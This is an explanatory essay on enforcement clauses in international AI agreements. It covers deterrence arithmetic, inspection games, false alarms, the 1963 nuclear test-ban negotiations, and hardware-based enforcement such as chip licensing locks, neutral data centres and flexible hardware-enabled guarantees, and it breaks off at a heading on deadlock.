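# Enforcement Clauses in International AI Agreements: Effects on Verification and on Political Durability

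## What it means to build enforcement into an AI agreement

An enforcement clause in an international agreement sets in advance the consequences for a party that breaks the agreement, refuses an inspection or leaves. Many treaties have no such clause. They list the parties' obligations and perhaps provide for inspectors, but leave each government to decide how to respond to a violation, whether with a protest, sanctions or, at the extreme, war. Some researchers who study agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have looked at building the consequences in from the start. This built-in enforcement can be legal, such as a penalty that applies without a further vote, or physical, such as computer chips that block forbidden computations.

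*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) gives several reasons for governments to want agreements on AI. Agreements could help them avoid the cost of an arms race and the wars it might cause, reduce accidents and misuse whose effects would cross borders, and gain from common rules for trade. But few governments will hold back their own developers unless they can tell that their rivals are holding back too.

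### Verification, enforcement and defection

Harack and colleagues define verification broadly, as any process by which the member states of an agreement can assess each other's compliance, using anything from spy satellites and inspectors to routine reports and software that checks logs. Some agreements can be verified without the other side's help. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century, for example, had no cooperative checks because nobody thought a country could hide a fleet under construction. AI is much harder to check from outside. A satellite can find a data centre, the warehouse of specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models, but it cannot show what the chips are computing. As of 2025, even detailed power readings taken inside the building did not reliably reveal what kind of work the chips were doing. Most checks on AI therefore need cooperation, in which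 one state, the Prover, tries to show that it is complying, and another state or an international body, the Verifier, examines the evidence. Some agreements require each state to act as both Prover and Verifier.

Verification has three purposes. It detects breaches, so that the other parties know when to respond. It deters breaches, because a government that expects to be caught is less likely to try. It also lets a compliant state show openly and repeatedly that it is complying, which matters a good deal between rivals who assume the worst of each other. A secret intelligence source may be excellent for detection but nearly useless for the other two purposes, because it cannot deter a government that does not know it exists, and no government can cite it as proof of its own compliance.

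Verification does little good if nobody acts on what it reveals. Harack and colleagues explain why with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Players who meet only once will both cheat. Players who meet repeatedly can cooperate, because whoever cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. This requires verification, so that each player can see when the other has cheated, and enforcement, so that each expects cheating to be punished. Cooperation also depends on δ, a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the probability that the players will meet again. Shortening the gap between a breach and the response moves δ towards 1, so even a fairly impatient government may keep its word if retaliation comes quickly enough.

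Game theorists call cheating on an agreement "defection." In a treaty, it covers breaking the agreement in secret, breaking it openly, and leaving it to gain an advantage. Verification mostly addresses secret breaches. Everyone can see an open breach or a withdrawal, and the consequences a state expects are what deter it from either. Durability is broader. It is how well an agreement survives changes of government, technology and relative power without breach, exit or slow decay. An agreement could have excellent verification and poor durability if, for example, a new president could withdraw from it without consequences.

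### The price of openness

Verification can also make the Prover less safe, because the openness that proves compliance can expose its secrets. Harack and colleagues treat this transparency-security trade-off as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. An inspector who visits a military base to count warheads may also learn about the base's weak points. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system, and one of the main reasons is that inspectors would have needed extensive access to the civilian biotechnology industry, including its trade secrets.

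The severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond the one fact in question, and what foreign intelligence services already know. A check that returned only a yes or no about compliance would expose nothing else. An ordinary inspection would also expose nothing new if spies had already seen everything the inspector would see.

AI looks difficult on the first two counts. A list of every advanced chip and its location would help a Verifier enormously, but a military that depends on those chips will not want an adversary to have it. The computation is sensitive too, because an inspector who can read a laboratory's training code closely enough to classify it may learn enough to imitate it. Part of the case for built-in enforcement is that it might let inspectors look at less.

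### A reference case

Suppose, for example, that the United States and China agree to declare every AI training run above a compute threshold and to let each other monitor those runs. No such agreement exists. A training run is the long computation that creates a model, and compute is the amount of calculation it uses. Compute is a natural thing to regulate because it depends on physical chips that can be counted and that come from a concentrated supply chain, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace.

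The Verifier in this agreement has to establish that the declared runs are what the Prover claims. This is comparatively tractable because a declaration is a concrete statement about a known place. Showing that there are no undeclared runs is much harder. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof, meaning that a state can easily show that it has something but needs great effort to show that it does not. The number of chips is finite, so the more of them the Verifier can account for, the fewer are left for cheating.

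Suppose, for illustration, that a run at the threshold would take 10% of a country's AI chips for three months, and that the Verifier can account for 80% of the chips with certainty. The unseen 20% could finish a forbidden run in six weeks. If the unseen share fell to 5%, the same run would take six months, giving the Verifier more time to notice it. Whether an unseen share of 20% is tolerable is a political question, and Harack and colleagues give no general answer. It surely depends on what the other side could do once it found out about a violation.

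A Prover might also try to split one large run into many small ones, each below the threshold. Developers can already train a single model across several data centres, and Harack and colleagues conservatively assume that they lose very little efficiency by doing so. They propose randomly sampling small jobs. If a Prover splits a run into 1,000 pieces and the Verifier examines each piece with a probability of 1%, the chance that every piece escapes examination is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. This understates the chance of evasion, because it assumes that all the pieces run on chips the Verifier can sample and that an examiner would always recognise a fragment of a forbidden run.

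Enforcement also takes time. The Prover follows or breaks the rule and later hands over a binding record of what it did. The Verifier checks that record later still, and a response comes only after the check. Provers tend to want long delays because old secrets are less dangerous to reveal. Verifiers want short ones because a government that finds a breach a year after the fact may find that the model it was worried about is already in use.

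Some of the tools needed to enforce an AI agreement do not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort.

### The claim and its caveat

The case for built-in enforcement is that it makes verification easier, by reducing what inspectors must find out, and makes the agreement more durable, by making states less likely to break it or leave. Harack and colleagues ask whether negotiators should embed some enforcement in the agreement itself for either reason.

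How enforcement affects verification and how it affects political durability are separate questions and could easily have different answers. If a US-China agreement required chips that would not start a large training run without a licence from a joint body, inspectors would no longer need to catch every illicit run afterwards, but they would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the chips. That is a different inspection problem and may not be a smaller one. A government that resented the joint body's hold over its industry might also want to leave the agreement sooner.

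Harack and colleagues argue that enforcement choices can significantly shape the verification problem that goes with them. Their examples are all physical and concern restrictions on what hardware will do, hardware that stops working when someone moves it, and the territory where the hardware is located. They do not claim that this "baked-in enforcement" would be enough to make an agreement politically credible, and they say that it outlines the strategic problem without settling it. They leave most other enforcement, from diplomacy to sanctions and war, outside the study. Their claim rests on reasoning about design, not on a trial, and extending it to fines or trade bans would require further argument.

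Built-in enforcement comes in several forms. Penalties are losses whose size the agreement sets in advance, so that a government can weigh them before it decides to cheat. Hardware locks in or around AI chips stop the chips from doing work the agreement forbids or has not licensed. Treaty-following AI agents would carry out tasks on their own but refuse any that break the agreement, which would leave a cheating government short of AI labor. Automatic legal consequences take effect when a defined trigger occurs, without a new decision. Under snapback, for example, suspended penalties return unless there is a decision to stop them. Trade restrictions deny violators, and sometimes countries that never joined, access to goods or markets they want.

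### Where things stand in December 2026

The nearest thing to a general treaty on AI is a framework convention that the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it are legally bound to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to report periodically to a conference of the parties. Parties are to settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means, and the convention sets no penalty for a breach. It also excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, so it would hardly apply to the training runs that most worry the United States and China.

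Newer initiatives have less legal force, though some aim at the right target. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Among other things, it urges UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. That list omits enforcement. The call is not binding and specifies no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch, as *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) noted. The next day President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *World leaders call for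 stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026).

A week later the White House produced an accord of its own. It is a domestic agreement between a president and six companies, but it is a good example of commitments without consequences. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the one-page document. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Most press accounts list the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, while The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) lists SpaceX instead of xAI. Elon Musk runs both and signed in person, so the accounts differ only on which company he signed for.

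The accord sets out a fair amount of checking but no consequence for a company that ignores it. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security Newswire article by a former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investments, notes that the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls. A government lawyer, it argues, would strike both words from a binding agreement because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a commitment. The word "will" appears only in a promise to hold regular meetings. The text also describes the companies as "committed" to the controls, which is a little firmer, and allows that the steps might one day become law. According to The News International, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that existing law would punish negligent companies, and safety advocates replied that such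 law applies only after the damage. Their disagreement reflects the choice between deciding on a response later and fixing the consequences beforehand.

The United States and China have even less in place between them. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Trump told reporters at the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. None of these arrangements, from the European convention to the incident channel, sets a fixed penalty for a breach.

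A treaty of the reference kind does not look close either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Scholars are nonetheless working on the checks such a treaty would need. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, American, Chinese and other researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into claims specific enough to check. The researchers describe verification by oversight, by proof and through infrastructure, and caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing before the two governments could accept them.

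## How the size of a penalty changes how much must be detected

A government considering cheating weighs how likely the other parties are to catch it against what it would lose if caught. The more it expects to lose, the smaller the chance of detection needed to deter it. This is the main reason to think a fixed penalty could make an AI agreement easier to verify, and a little algebra gives an idea of how much easier.

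### The deterrence condition

Suppose a state gains G from a breach that the other parties do not discover and loses L from one they do, both relative to complying. If the probability of discovery is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. The state therefore does worse on average by cheating than by complying when p is greater than G/(G + L).

Suppose G is 100, in whatever unit the government cares about, and that each inspection has a 5% chance of finding the breach, regardless of how the other inspections went. The chance that n inspections all miss it is 0.95 to the power of n, which gives the number of inspections needed for each size of penalty:

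| Loss if caught (L) | Detection probability needed | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 50% | 14 |
| 400 | above 20% | 5 |
| 900 | above 10% | 3 |

The first increases in the penalty save the most inspections. Raising the loss from 100 to 400 saves nine inspections, while raising it from 400 to 900 saves only two more. Above 1,900, one inspection would be enough. At least one is needed however large the penalty, because a penalty cannot deter a state that runs no risk of discovery.

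The condition assumes that a government decides by expected gains and losses and knows its chance of being caught. A government that overestimates its ability to hide violations may cheat even when p is well above the threshold.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a pause in frontier AI development between two rival countries. In its main example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not find out in time, and 1.0 if the other finds out and resumes development. So G is 0.7, L is 1.5 and the threshold is about 32%. These payoffs are illustrative and not based on data. The model has no fine, so a country caught cheating loses only the benefits of cooperation, as both countries return to the race they would have had without an agreement. If the treaty imposed a further loss of 1.5 on a country caught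 cheating, the threshold would drop to about 19%, and monitoring could be only slightly more than half as intense.

### From criminal law to inspection games

The idea predates AI. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator who expects to come out ahead anyway. He considered four possible consequences of discovery: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. Gan's countries only restore the old situation. An enforcement clause is mostly an attempt to promise more than that.

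A few years later, the economist Gary Becker built a theory of law enforcement on similar arithmetic. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), he assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Police and courts cost money, whereas a fine mostly moves money from one person to another. If offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few of them and punish those severely.

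Becker did not think this settled the matter. Offenders who like taking risks respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, and the evidence on American felonies at the time supported this. Judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very harsh. Both points apply to treaties. Nobody knows whether governments in an AI race would seek out risk, but if they did, heavy penalties would replace fewer inspections than the table suggests.

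Game theorists meanwhile studied the inspector as a second player with its own costs and temptations. Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn introduced these inspection games in the early 1960s, with American and Soviet arms control in mind. In the simplest version, which *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) reproduces, a violator gains 2 if there is no inspection and loses 1 if there is one. If complying has a payoff of zero either way, the inspector must inspect more than two-thirds of the time to deter a violation, which matches the formula above.

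Such a game usually has no stable outcome in which either side is predictable. A state certain of being inspected would comply, an inspector certain of compliance would save the expense of inspecting, and the state would then cheat. Both sides therefore act at random, each with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options. A heavier penalty reduces how often the inspector inspects but does not change how often the state cheats, because the rate of cheating depends only on the inspector's payoffs. Suppose that the inspector gains 1 by catching a violation, loses 2 by missing one and loses 1 by inspecting a state that is complying. The state will then cheat a quarter of the time. Raising its penalty from 1 to 4 halves the rate of inspection, from two-thirds to one-third, but the state still cheats a quarter of the time.

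A heavier penalty can tempt an inspectorate to inspect less, unless it has committed itself beforehand. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) uses the term "leadership" for an inspector announcing a strategy and being bound to follow it. A treaty can create this commitment by fixing the rate of random inspections.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models inspectors who have only a few visits to spread over many periods, while the inspected state can count the visits. The penalty is a multiple, b, of the reward for a successful violation. In a case with ten periods, two inspections and one intended violation, where an inspector who comes at the right time always finds the violation, the state can expect to gain 64% of the reward when b is 1, 36% when b is 4 and 17% when b is 9. With b at 1, the inspectors would need five visits to bring the figure down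 to 20%, so raising b from 1 to 9 reduces the state's expected gain slightly more than adding three visits does.

The state's expected gain never reaches zero, however large the penalty b, because once the state has seen the second inspection, it can violate safely in any remaining period. In von Stengel's model, even an inspector who commits to a schedule secures compliance only while visits remain. For an AI agreement, this is an argument against a small annual inspection quota that a government can see being used up.

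### Penalties that nobody would impose

L should be the loss a cheat actually expects, which may be much smaller than the one in the treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual options: answering a breach in kind, sanctions, export controls, withdrawing security guarantees or a share in the benefits of AI, and cyber or military attacks. All of these also hurt the countries that use them, so a government might well hesitate to cut off a large trading partner over a training run.

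Suppose negotiators set a penalty of 900 and plan three inspections, but governments expect the others to reduce the penalty to 100. Three inspections catch about 14% of breaches, while deterrence at the lower penalty requires catching 50%. The agreement would then be worse than one with a smaller written penalty and more inspections. A clause can help by making the response harder to avoid, but someone must still be willing to carry it out.

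Gan worked out when it would be rational to respond to a violation by restarting AI development. The responding country recovers a share of strategic control over AI, but it pays for the extra development and accepts a greater risk of catastrophe in a two-sided race. In the main example, which assumes that a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, the gain is 1.2 and the loss is 0.8, so the threat is credible. With the 80% chance that Gan's model of AI development produces, the leading country would rather keep waiting than race, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible again after about six months of safety research during the pause, because the research makes a race less dangerous. These figures are not estimates of the real risks. But the threat is less credible when racing is more dangerous, so people who want a pause because they think racing is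 extremely dangerous have reason to doubt that a return to racing would work as the penalty.

### When the gain is too large or the penalty too late

G may also be far larger than 100. A lead in AI might let a country disable its rival's weapons or dominate the world economy, or its leaders might believe it would. If L stays at 900, increasing G to 9,000 raises the required detection probability from 10% to 91%, and the number of inspections from three to 47. If a government believed that winning would make it too powerful to punish, L would shrink as G grew.

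In *Proving the Negative*, an August article for the security website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that two countries may agree to monitoring if neither thinks a small lead would last. If a lead would be decisive, the country behind may still welcome a warning system, but the country ahead has no incentive to join one.

Gan finds something similar for two countries with equal capability. If merely pulling ahead is decisive, a secret advance succeeds at once and no finite amount of monitoring deters it. If a breakout takes 12 months of full-speed progress to become decisive, the agreement can hold, but in the main example only for about the first year. Whether an agreement can hold therefore depends a good deal on how long an AI lead a country would need before it could do something irreversible with it.

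The p in the formula has to be the probability of discovering a violation while a response can still take away the gain or impose the loss. A regime that finds a forbidden run only after a state has trained and copied the model provides, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning". A fine at that point is better than nothing, but a government that has secured the advantage may simply pay it.

In Gan's model, the time available to detect a breach shrinks as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips without using them to build stronger models, so a country that starts cheating later starts with more computing power. At the beginning of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that kept to the pause. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between the two has not changed. If the follower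 broke the agreement after one year and the other side discovered this ten months later, the follower would already have caught up.

Suppose that inspectors come once a month and each visit has the same 5% chance as before of finding the breach. In 12 months they have a 46% chance of finding it, and a loss of about 118 is enough to deter a gain of 100. In six months the chance is 26%, and the loss must exceed 277. An agreement that kept its inspections constant would need to raise its penalties over the years.

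Relying on a large penalty also leaves a lot of risk if deterrence fails. At Gan's 32% threshold, a rational government would not cheat, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that chance to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, more than either country in the example would agree to pay for. A large penalty therefore suits governments that trust each other to act rationally, but it gives much less reassurance to a government that fears a reckless leader on the other side.

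### The route inspectors watch least

The table treats p as a single number, but a state can choose how to cheat. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose the route least likely to be detected, so the regime is about as effective as its weakest part. If inspectors catch 80% of false declarations about known data centres but 5% of hidden ones, then p is roughly 5%, and the loss must exceed 19 times the gain to deter cheating.

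Repeated inspections do not help much if they all miss for the same reason. For example, 14 visits to declared sites will all miss a cluster at an undeclared site. I assumed that the 5% chances in the table are independent when I combined them, but a state that hides its chips well would try to make the inspections fail together.

Hidden facilities seem to be the hardest violations to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden computing capacity is the first task to become impossible as the amount of computation needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably spot facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Hundreds of thousands to millions of advanced chips have no known owner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready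 Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors who worked alongside a laboratory's staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make it extremely hard to conduct an unapproved training run unnoticed. That seems plausible for laboratories the inspectors know about. For hidden ones, negotiators would be relying on a very large penalty to make up for a very small probability of detection, p.

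### What false alarms do to a harsh penalty

The discussion so far has assumed that inspectors accuse only states that have violated the agreement. In practice they can also accuse a state that is complying, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) considers both this error and the more familiar one of missing a violation.

Suppose that 5% of states cheat, and that a test catches 80% of cheating states but wrongly flags 5% of compliant ones. Out of 1,000 tests, 50 would be of cheating states and 950 of compliant ones, producing on average 40 true alarms and 47.5 false ones, so only about 46% of alarms would be true. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of compliant states, about 81% of alarms would be true, and at 0.1%, about 98%. A 46% chance of guilt is a good reason to ask a state for an explanation but a poor one for cutting off its supply of chips.

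Heavier penalties increase an innocent state's expected loss from false findings, even though they allow fewer inspections. Suppose each inspection in the earlier table has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a breach. With a loss of 100 and 14 inspections, an innocent state has a 51% chance of at least one false finding and an expected loss of about 51. With a loss of 900 and three inspections, the chance drops to 14%, but the expected loss rises to 128. To bring the expected loss back to 51, inspectors would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 2% per inspection.

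False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a state that may suffer the penalty anyway has less to lose by cheating. If a compliant state faces a probability a of wrongful punishment, the detection threshold rises from G/(G + L) to (G + aL)/(G + L). With a gain of 100, a loss of 900 and a 5% risk of wrongful punishment, the others must catch 14.5% of breaches instead of 10%. Increasing the penalty lowers this threshold towards a, but never below it.

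One remedy is to test again before punishing. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 93% of double alarms are true. However, requiring both alarms catches only 64% of cheats, and the second test takes time. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to doubtful evidence in steps, starting with requests for clarification, then moving to focused investigation, more intrusive checks and finally a temporary shutdown of suspect computing clusters. They also suggest partial penalties, to deter states from committing many ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one. An automatic trigger would leave less room for this kind of judgement, so it would have to require unusually clear evidence.

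### Three inspections or seven

Even if governments knew every error rate exactly, they would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this in 1963, when negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect tests in the air or under water from abroad, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors to Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union suspected that they would be spies.

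According to TIME, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960, and the Soviet Union offered three but withdrew the offer the following year. The Arms Control Association reports that Khrushchev again offered two or three in a letter of December 1962. Kennedy replied that the American request had already fallen from 12–20 to 8–10. By February 1963 the request was seven. A press report from that April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past), described a further Western compromise, believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

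Better instruments explain some of the change in the American position. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that advances in seismology had made the insistence on inspections look unwarranted, although the government still held that the Soviet Union could conceal tests below five kilotons. But Kennedy administration officials with access to the same science disagreed over how many inspections the administration needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Daley reads each number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

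The deterrence condition helps to explain why science could not settle how many inspections were needed. Suppose, for illustration, that each inspection had a 5% chance of exposing a secret test. Three inspections a year would catch 14% of secret tests and seven would catch 30%. Three would be enough if Moscow expected to lose more than six times what it stood to gain from a secret test, and seven if it expected to lose more than 2.3 times as much. Seismologists could estimate the 5%, but politicians had to judge how much a small secret test was worth and how the United States would respond to one. Real inspections would have followed up suspicious tremors, so the true odds would have been different, but politicians would still have had to make both judgments.

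In July 1963 the negotiators concluded a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. As JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, this removed the need for on-site inspections. An AI agreement could similarly cover only very large data centres, but it would then permit whatever a state could do in smaller ones.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

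Daley uses the 1963 dispute to introduce a broader argument that solving one verification problem for AI can worsen another. The argument starts from the transparency-security trade-off in an agreement much like the reference case. Chip inventories and network traffic that help confirm a declaration would also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power.

A government that fears this will restrict the data it hands over, which makes the other side less sure that the government is complying. Better analysis, probably with AI, can extract more from the restricted data, but it can also extract more secrets, including from records that a rival has stored for years, so the inspected government becomes even more cautious. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access.

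Daley proposes to slow this loop with monitoring channels that reveal only whether a state is complying and let that state check what the monitor collected. Rival experts would also test claims about possible evasion together before negotiating positions harden. Daley admits that it is conjecture whether these channels would work against a determined state. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but that is far from a working treaty. The argument for the loop comes from arms-control history, and an easy way to prove compliance without revealing anything else would break much of the loop.

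Harsh penalties would probably speed up the loop. A government facing a loss of 900 will contest the evidence harder than one facing a loss of 100, and its accusers will need to see more of its secrets to make their case. Daley favours graduated consequences, such as enhanced inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access, and wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach. Enhanced inspection can clear an innocent state, but only by giving its rival the closer look that the state was trying to avoid.

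## Enforcement built into chips and data centers

A penalty works only if someone is willing to impose it after a breach. Harack and colleagues consider three physical forms of enforcement that depend less on that willingness.

### Permission before the computation

A chip with a licensing lock runs at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence, a short digital message that expires after a set time. The issuer signs the message with a secret key and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key, so nobody without the secret key can forge a licence. Intel already uses a similar scheme in some of its processors. Licences can arrive over a network, or offline to a military that keeps its chips disconnected.

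A government planning to leave the agreement might stockpile licences first. To prevent this, the issuer can send the chip a random string at each renewal and require the chip to return it encrypted with its private key, so nobody can prepare the response in advance. Inspectors can also visit when a renewal is late, since someone may have switched the chip off to tamper with it.

Licences that only switch chips on and off would have to last a few days at most. In the earlier example, a forbidden run needs 10% of a country's chips for three months. If the work divided perfectly, the same run would need all of the country's chips for about nine days. A government that renewed its licences for a month and then left the agreement could finish the run with three weeks to spare. A lock that restricts the kind of work a chip does can last much longer.

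Limits on the connections between chips can restrict their use without a licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses wiring chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry the text that a model exchanges with its users, but not the much larger volume of updates that chips send each other when they train a model together. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need physical access to the machines but not to the code. Better methods of training across slow connections would weaken the limit over time.

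Hardware at the data centre's boundary can also encrypt every outgoing file with keys from both the Prover and the Verifier, so neither can read a copy of a model without the other's key. The parties can then check the model later, in a place they both trust, because nobody can use it elsewhere in the meantime.

### Hardware that stops working when someone moves it

Many nuclear weapons have permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised people from using them. AI chips could have similar locks if governments were unwilling to let stolen chips keep working. In one version, a chip exchanges messages with a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of two milliseconds or less shows that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. If the chip gets no reply in time, it locks. The server's owner could therefore decide where chips work, but could not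 single out one customer's chips. Inspectors would have less need to hunt for smuggled chips, since the chips would be of little use to smugglers.

Harack and colleagues note that AI chips often need maintenance or fail altogether, so losing contact with one is not reliable evidence of tampering. If a data centre had 100,000 chips and 5% of them failed each year, about 14 would lose contact every day, and an agreement that treated each loss as a breach would produce false accusations daily. A milder automatic consequence seems more sensible. Harack and colleagues suggest that a sealed data centre the size of a shipping container should have to be reinspected if it loses contact for more than an agreed number of seconds.

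A government with enough time and money could probably break any hardware lock eventually. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) therefore argues that the standard should be tamper evidence rather than absolute tamper-proofing. The hardware would have to show that someone has interfered with it, much as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. This goal is more realistic, but it only works if an inspector eventually looks at the hardware.

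### Computers that a departing state would lose

A neutral data centre is one that a third country or an international institution controls and that both the Prover and the Verifier monitor. Harack and colleagues propose it mainly for verification. The Prover would send in encrypted records of its computations, the Verifier would send in its tests, and the machines would return a result without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Countries could also train and run their models there, and a country that did so would leave behind the computing power it had placed there if it withdrew from the agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could move computing power into neutral territory gradually and in step, so that each reassured the other as the amount there grew.

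Such a deposit would punish a country for leaving the agreement but would do little to prevent a breach. Suppose the country in the example keeps 30% of its chips abroad. If it leaves, it can still do the forbidden run at home, in 13 days instead of nine, but it loses the use of the chips abroad for everything else. If its government valued those chips at 300 and expected to lose 100 in other ways, its total loss would rise to 400. The chance of detection needed to deter a gain of 100 would then fall from 50% to 20%, as in the earlier table.

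Withholding a state's deposited chips harms the other parties less than imposing sanctions would. The host only has to refuse to return the chips, although that may be hard if a great power wants them back. A state that cheats secretly at home keeps its deposit until it is caught, so inspections are still necessary. Chips also lose value as better ones come out, so governments would have to keep adding to the deposit.

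The host country is also a risk, because it can seize a building on its own territory whatever the agreement says about who guards it. Using several centres in different countries would limit what any one host could demand. Each party might also insist on the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory if someone attacked the site.

If the Prover runs the licensing system and the Verifier only watches every licence it issues, the Verifier learns what it needs to know, but the Prover can leave the agreement with all its hardware working. If the Verifier runs the system, the Prover could lose the use of its own chips by leaving. This makes for a strong commitment but gives a rival some control over the Prover's computing. Harack and colleagues compare a mutual version to nuclear deterrence, in which each side accepts being vulnerable to the other.

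The parties could also divide the power to issue licences among several key holders, who would have to act together. If there were five key holders and all had to take part, each would have a veto, and an attacker who destroyed one key could stop all future licences. If fewer were enough, the system would still work after losing a key, but the others could outvote the country that owned the chips. Inspectors could learn much the same under any of these arrangements, but a country that left could lose anywhere from almost none to most of its AI capacity, depending on the arrangement.

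### How a ruleset agreement would work

Whoever issues licences can abuse them by refusing one to a rival for reasons unrelated to the agreement. A ruleset agreement tries to avoid this by putting the same rules on every chip. The fullest proposal uses flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set it out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a study for ARIA, a British public research funder. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the device as a sealed, tamper-proof box containing an AI chip and a small supervisor processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer.

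The supervisor could prove facts about the chip's work to outsiders, or it could stop the work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine agreements of both kinds. In a verification-only agreement, the devices report on compliance and governments decide how to respond. In a ruleset agreement, the devices block violations themselves. A rule would go through roughly these steps:

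1. The parties agree on a rule that a processor can check from technical facts alone. For example, chips may not train a model above a compute threshold unless the model passes certain safety tests.
2. Engineers write the rule into an update of the device's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Each state with a right of approval examines the update and signs it with its private key.
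3. The chip's owner loads the update. The supervisor processor has held the approvers' public keys since assembly, and it installs the update only if all the required signatures are there.
4. The supervisor checks the chip's work against the rules and blocks anything they forbid. It also prevents the owner from going back to an older version.
5. The update expires, perhaps after three months, according to a clock inside the device. The approvers have to sign a new update or extend the old one before then. Otherwise the device locks.

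Expiry is meant to make everyone adopt the current rules. Without it, a state could quietly delay installing a stricter update until its rivals had installed it, and would then be the only one able to break the new rule. Aarne and Petrie suggest the first versions might last only a month, so that engineers could fix mistakes quickly.

#### Who signs

In the basic design, every approver has to sign every change. The approvers would be a few major states or blocs, and smaller states might share one signature. Unanimity makes it hard for any group to use the rules against one country. But it also lets the approver least worried about AI risk limit how strict the rules can be, and changes may come slowly while the technology moves fast.

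The alternative is a supermajority vote. If seven of ten votes are enough, a state needs four votes to block a change by itself. A state with fewer could find the others approving a rule that slowed the type of chip it mostly used or pressed it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie think that major states would therefore insist on a veto, which seems hard to doubt for the United States and China. Some states might still prefer a supermajority as protection against one country becoming too powerful, if they did not know which country that would be.

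#### What happens on deadlock

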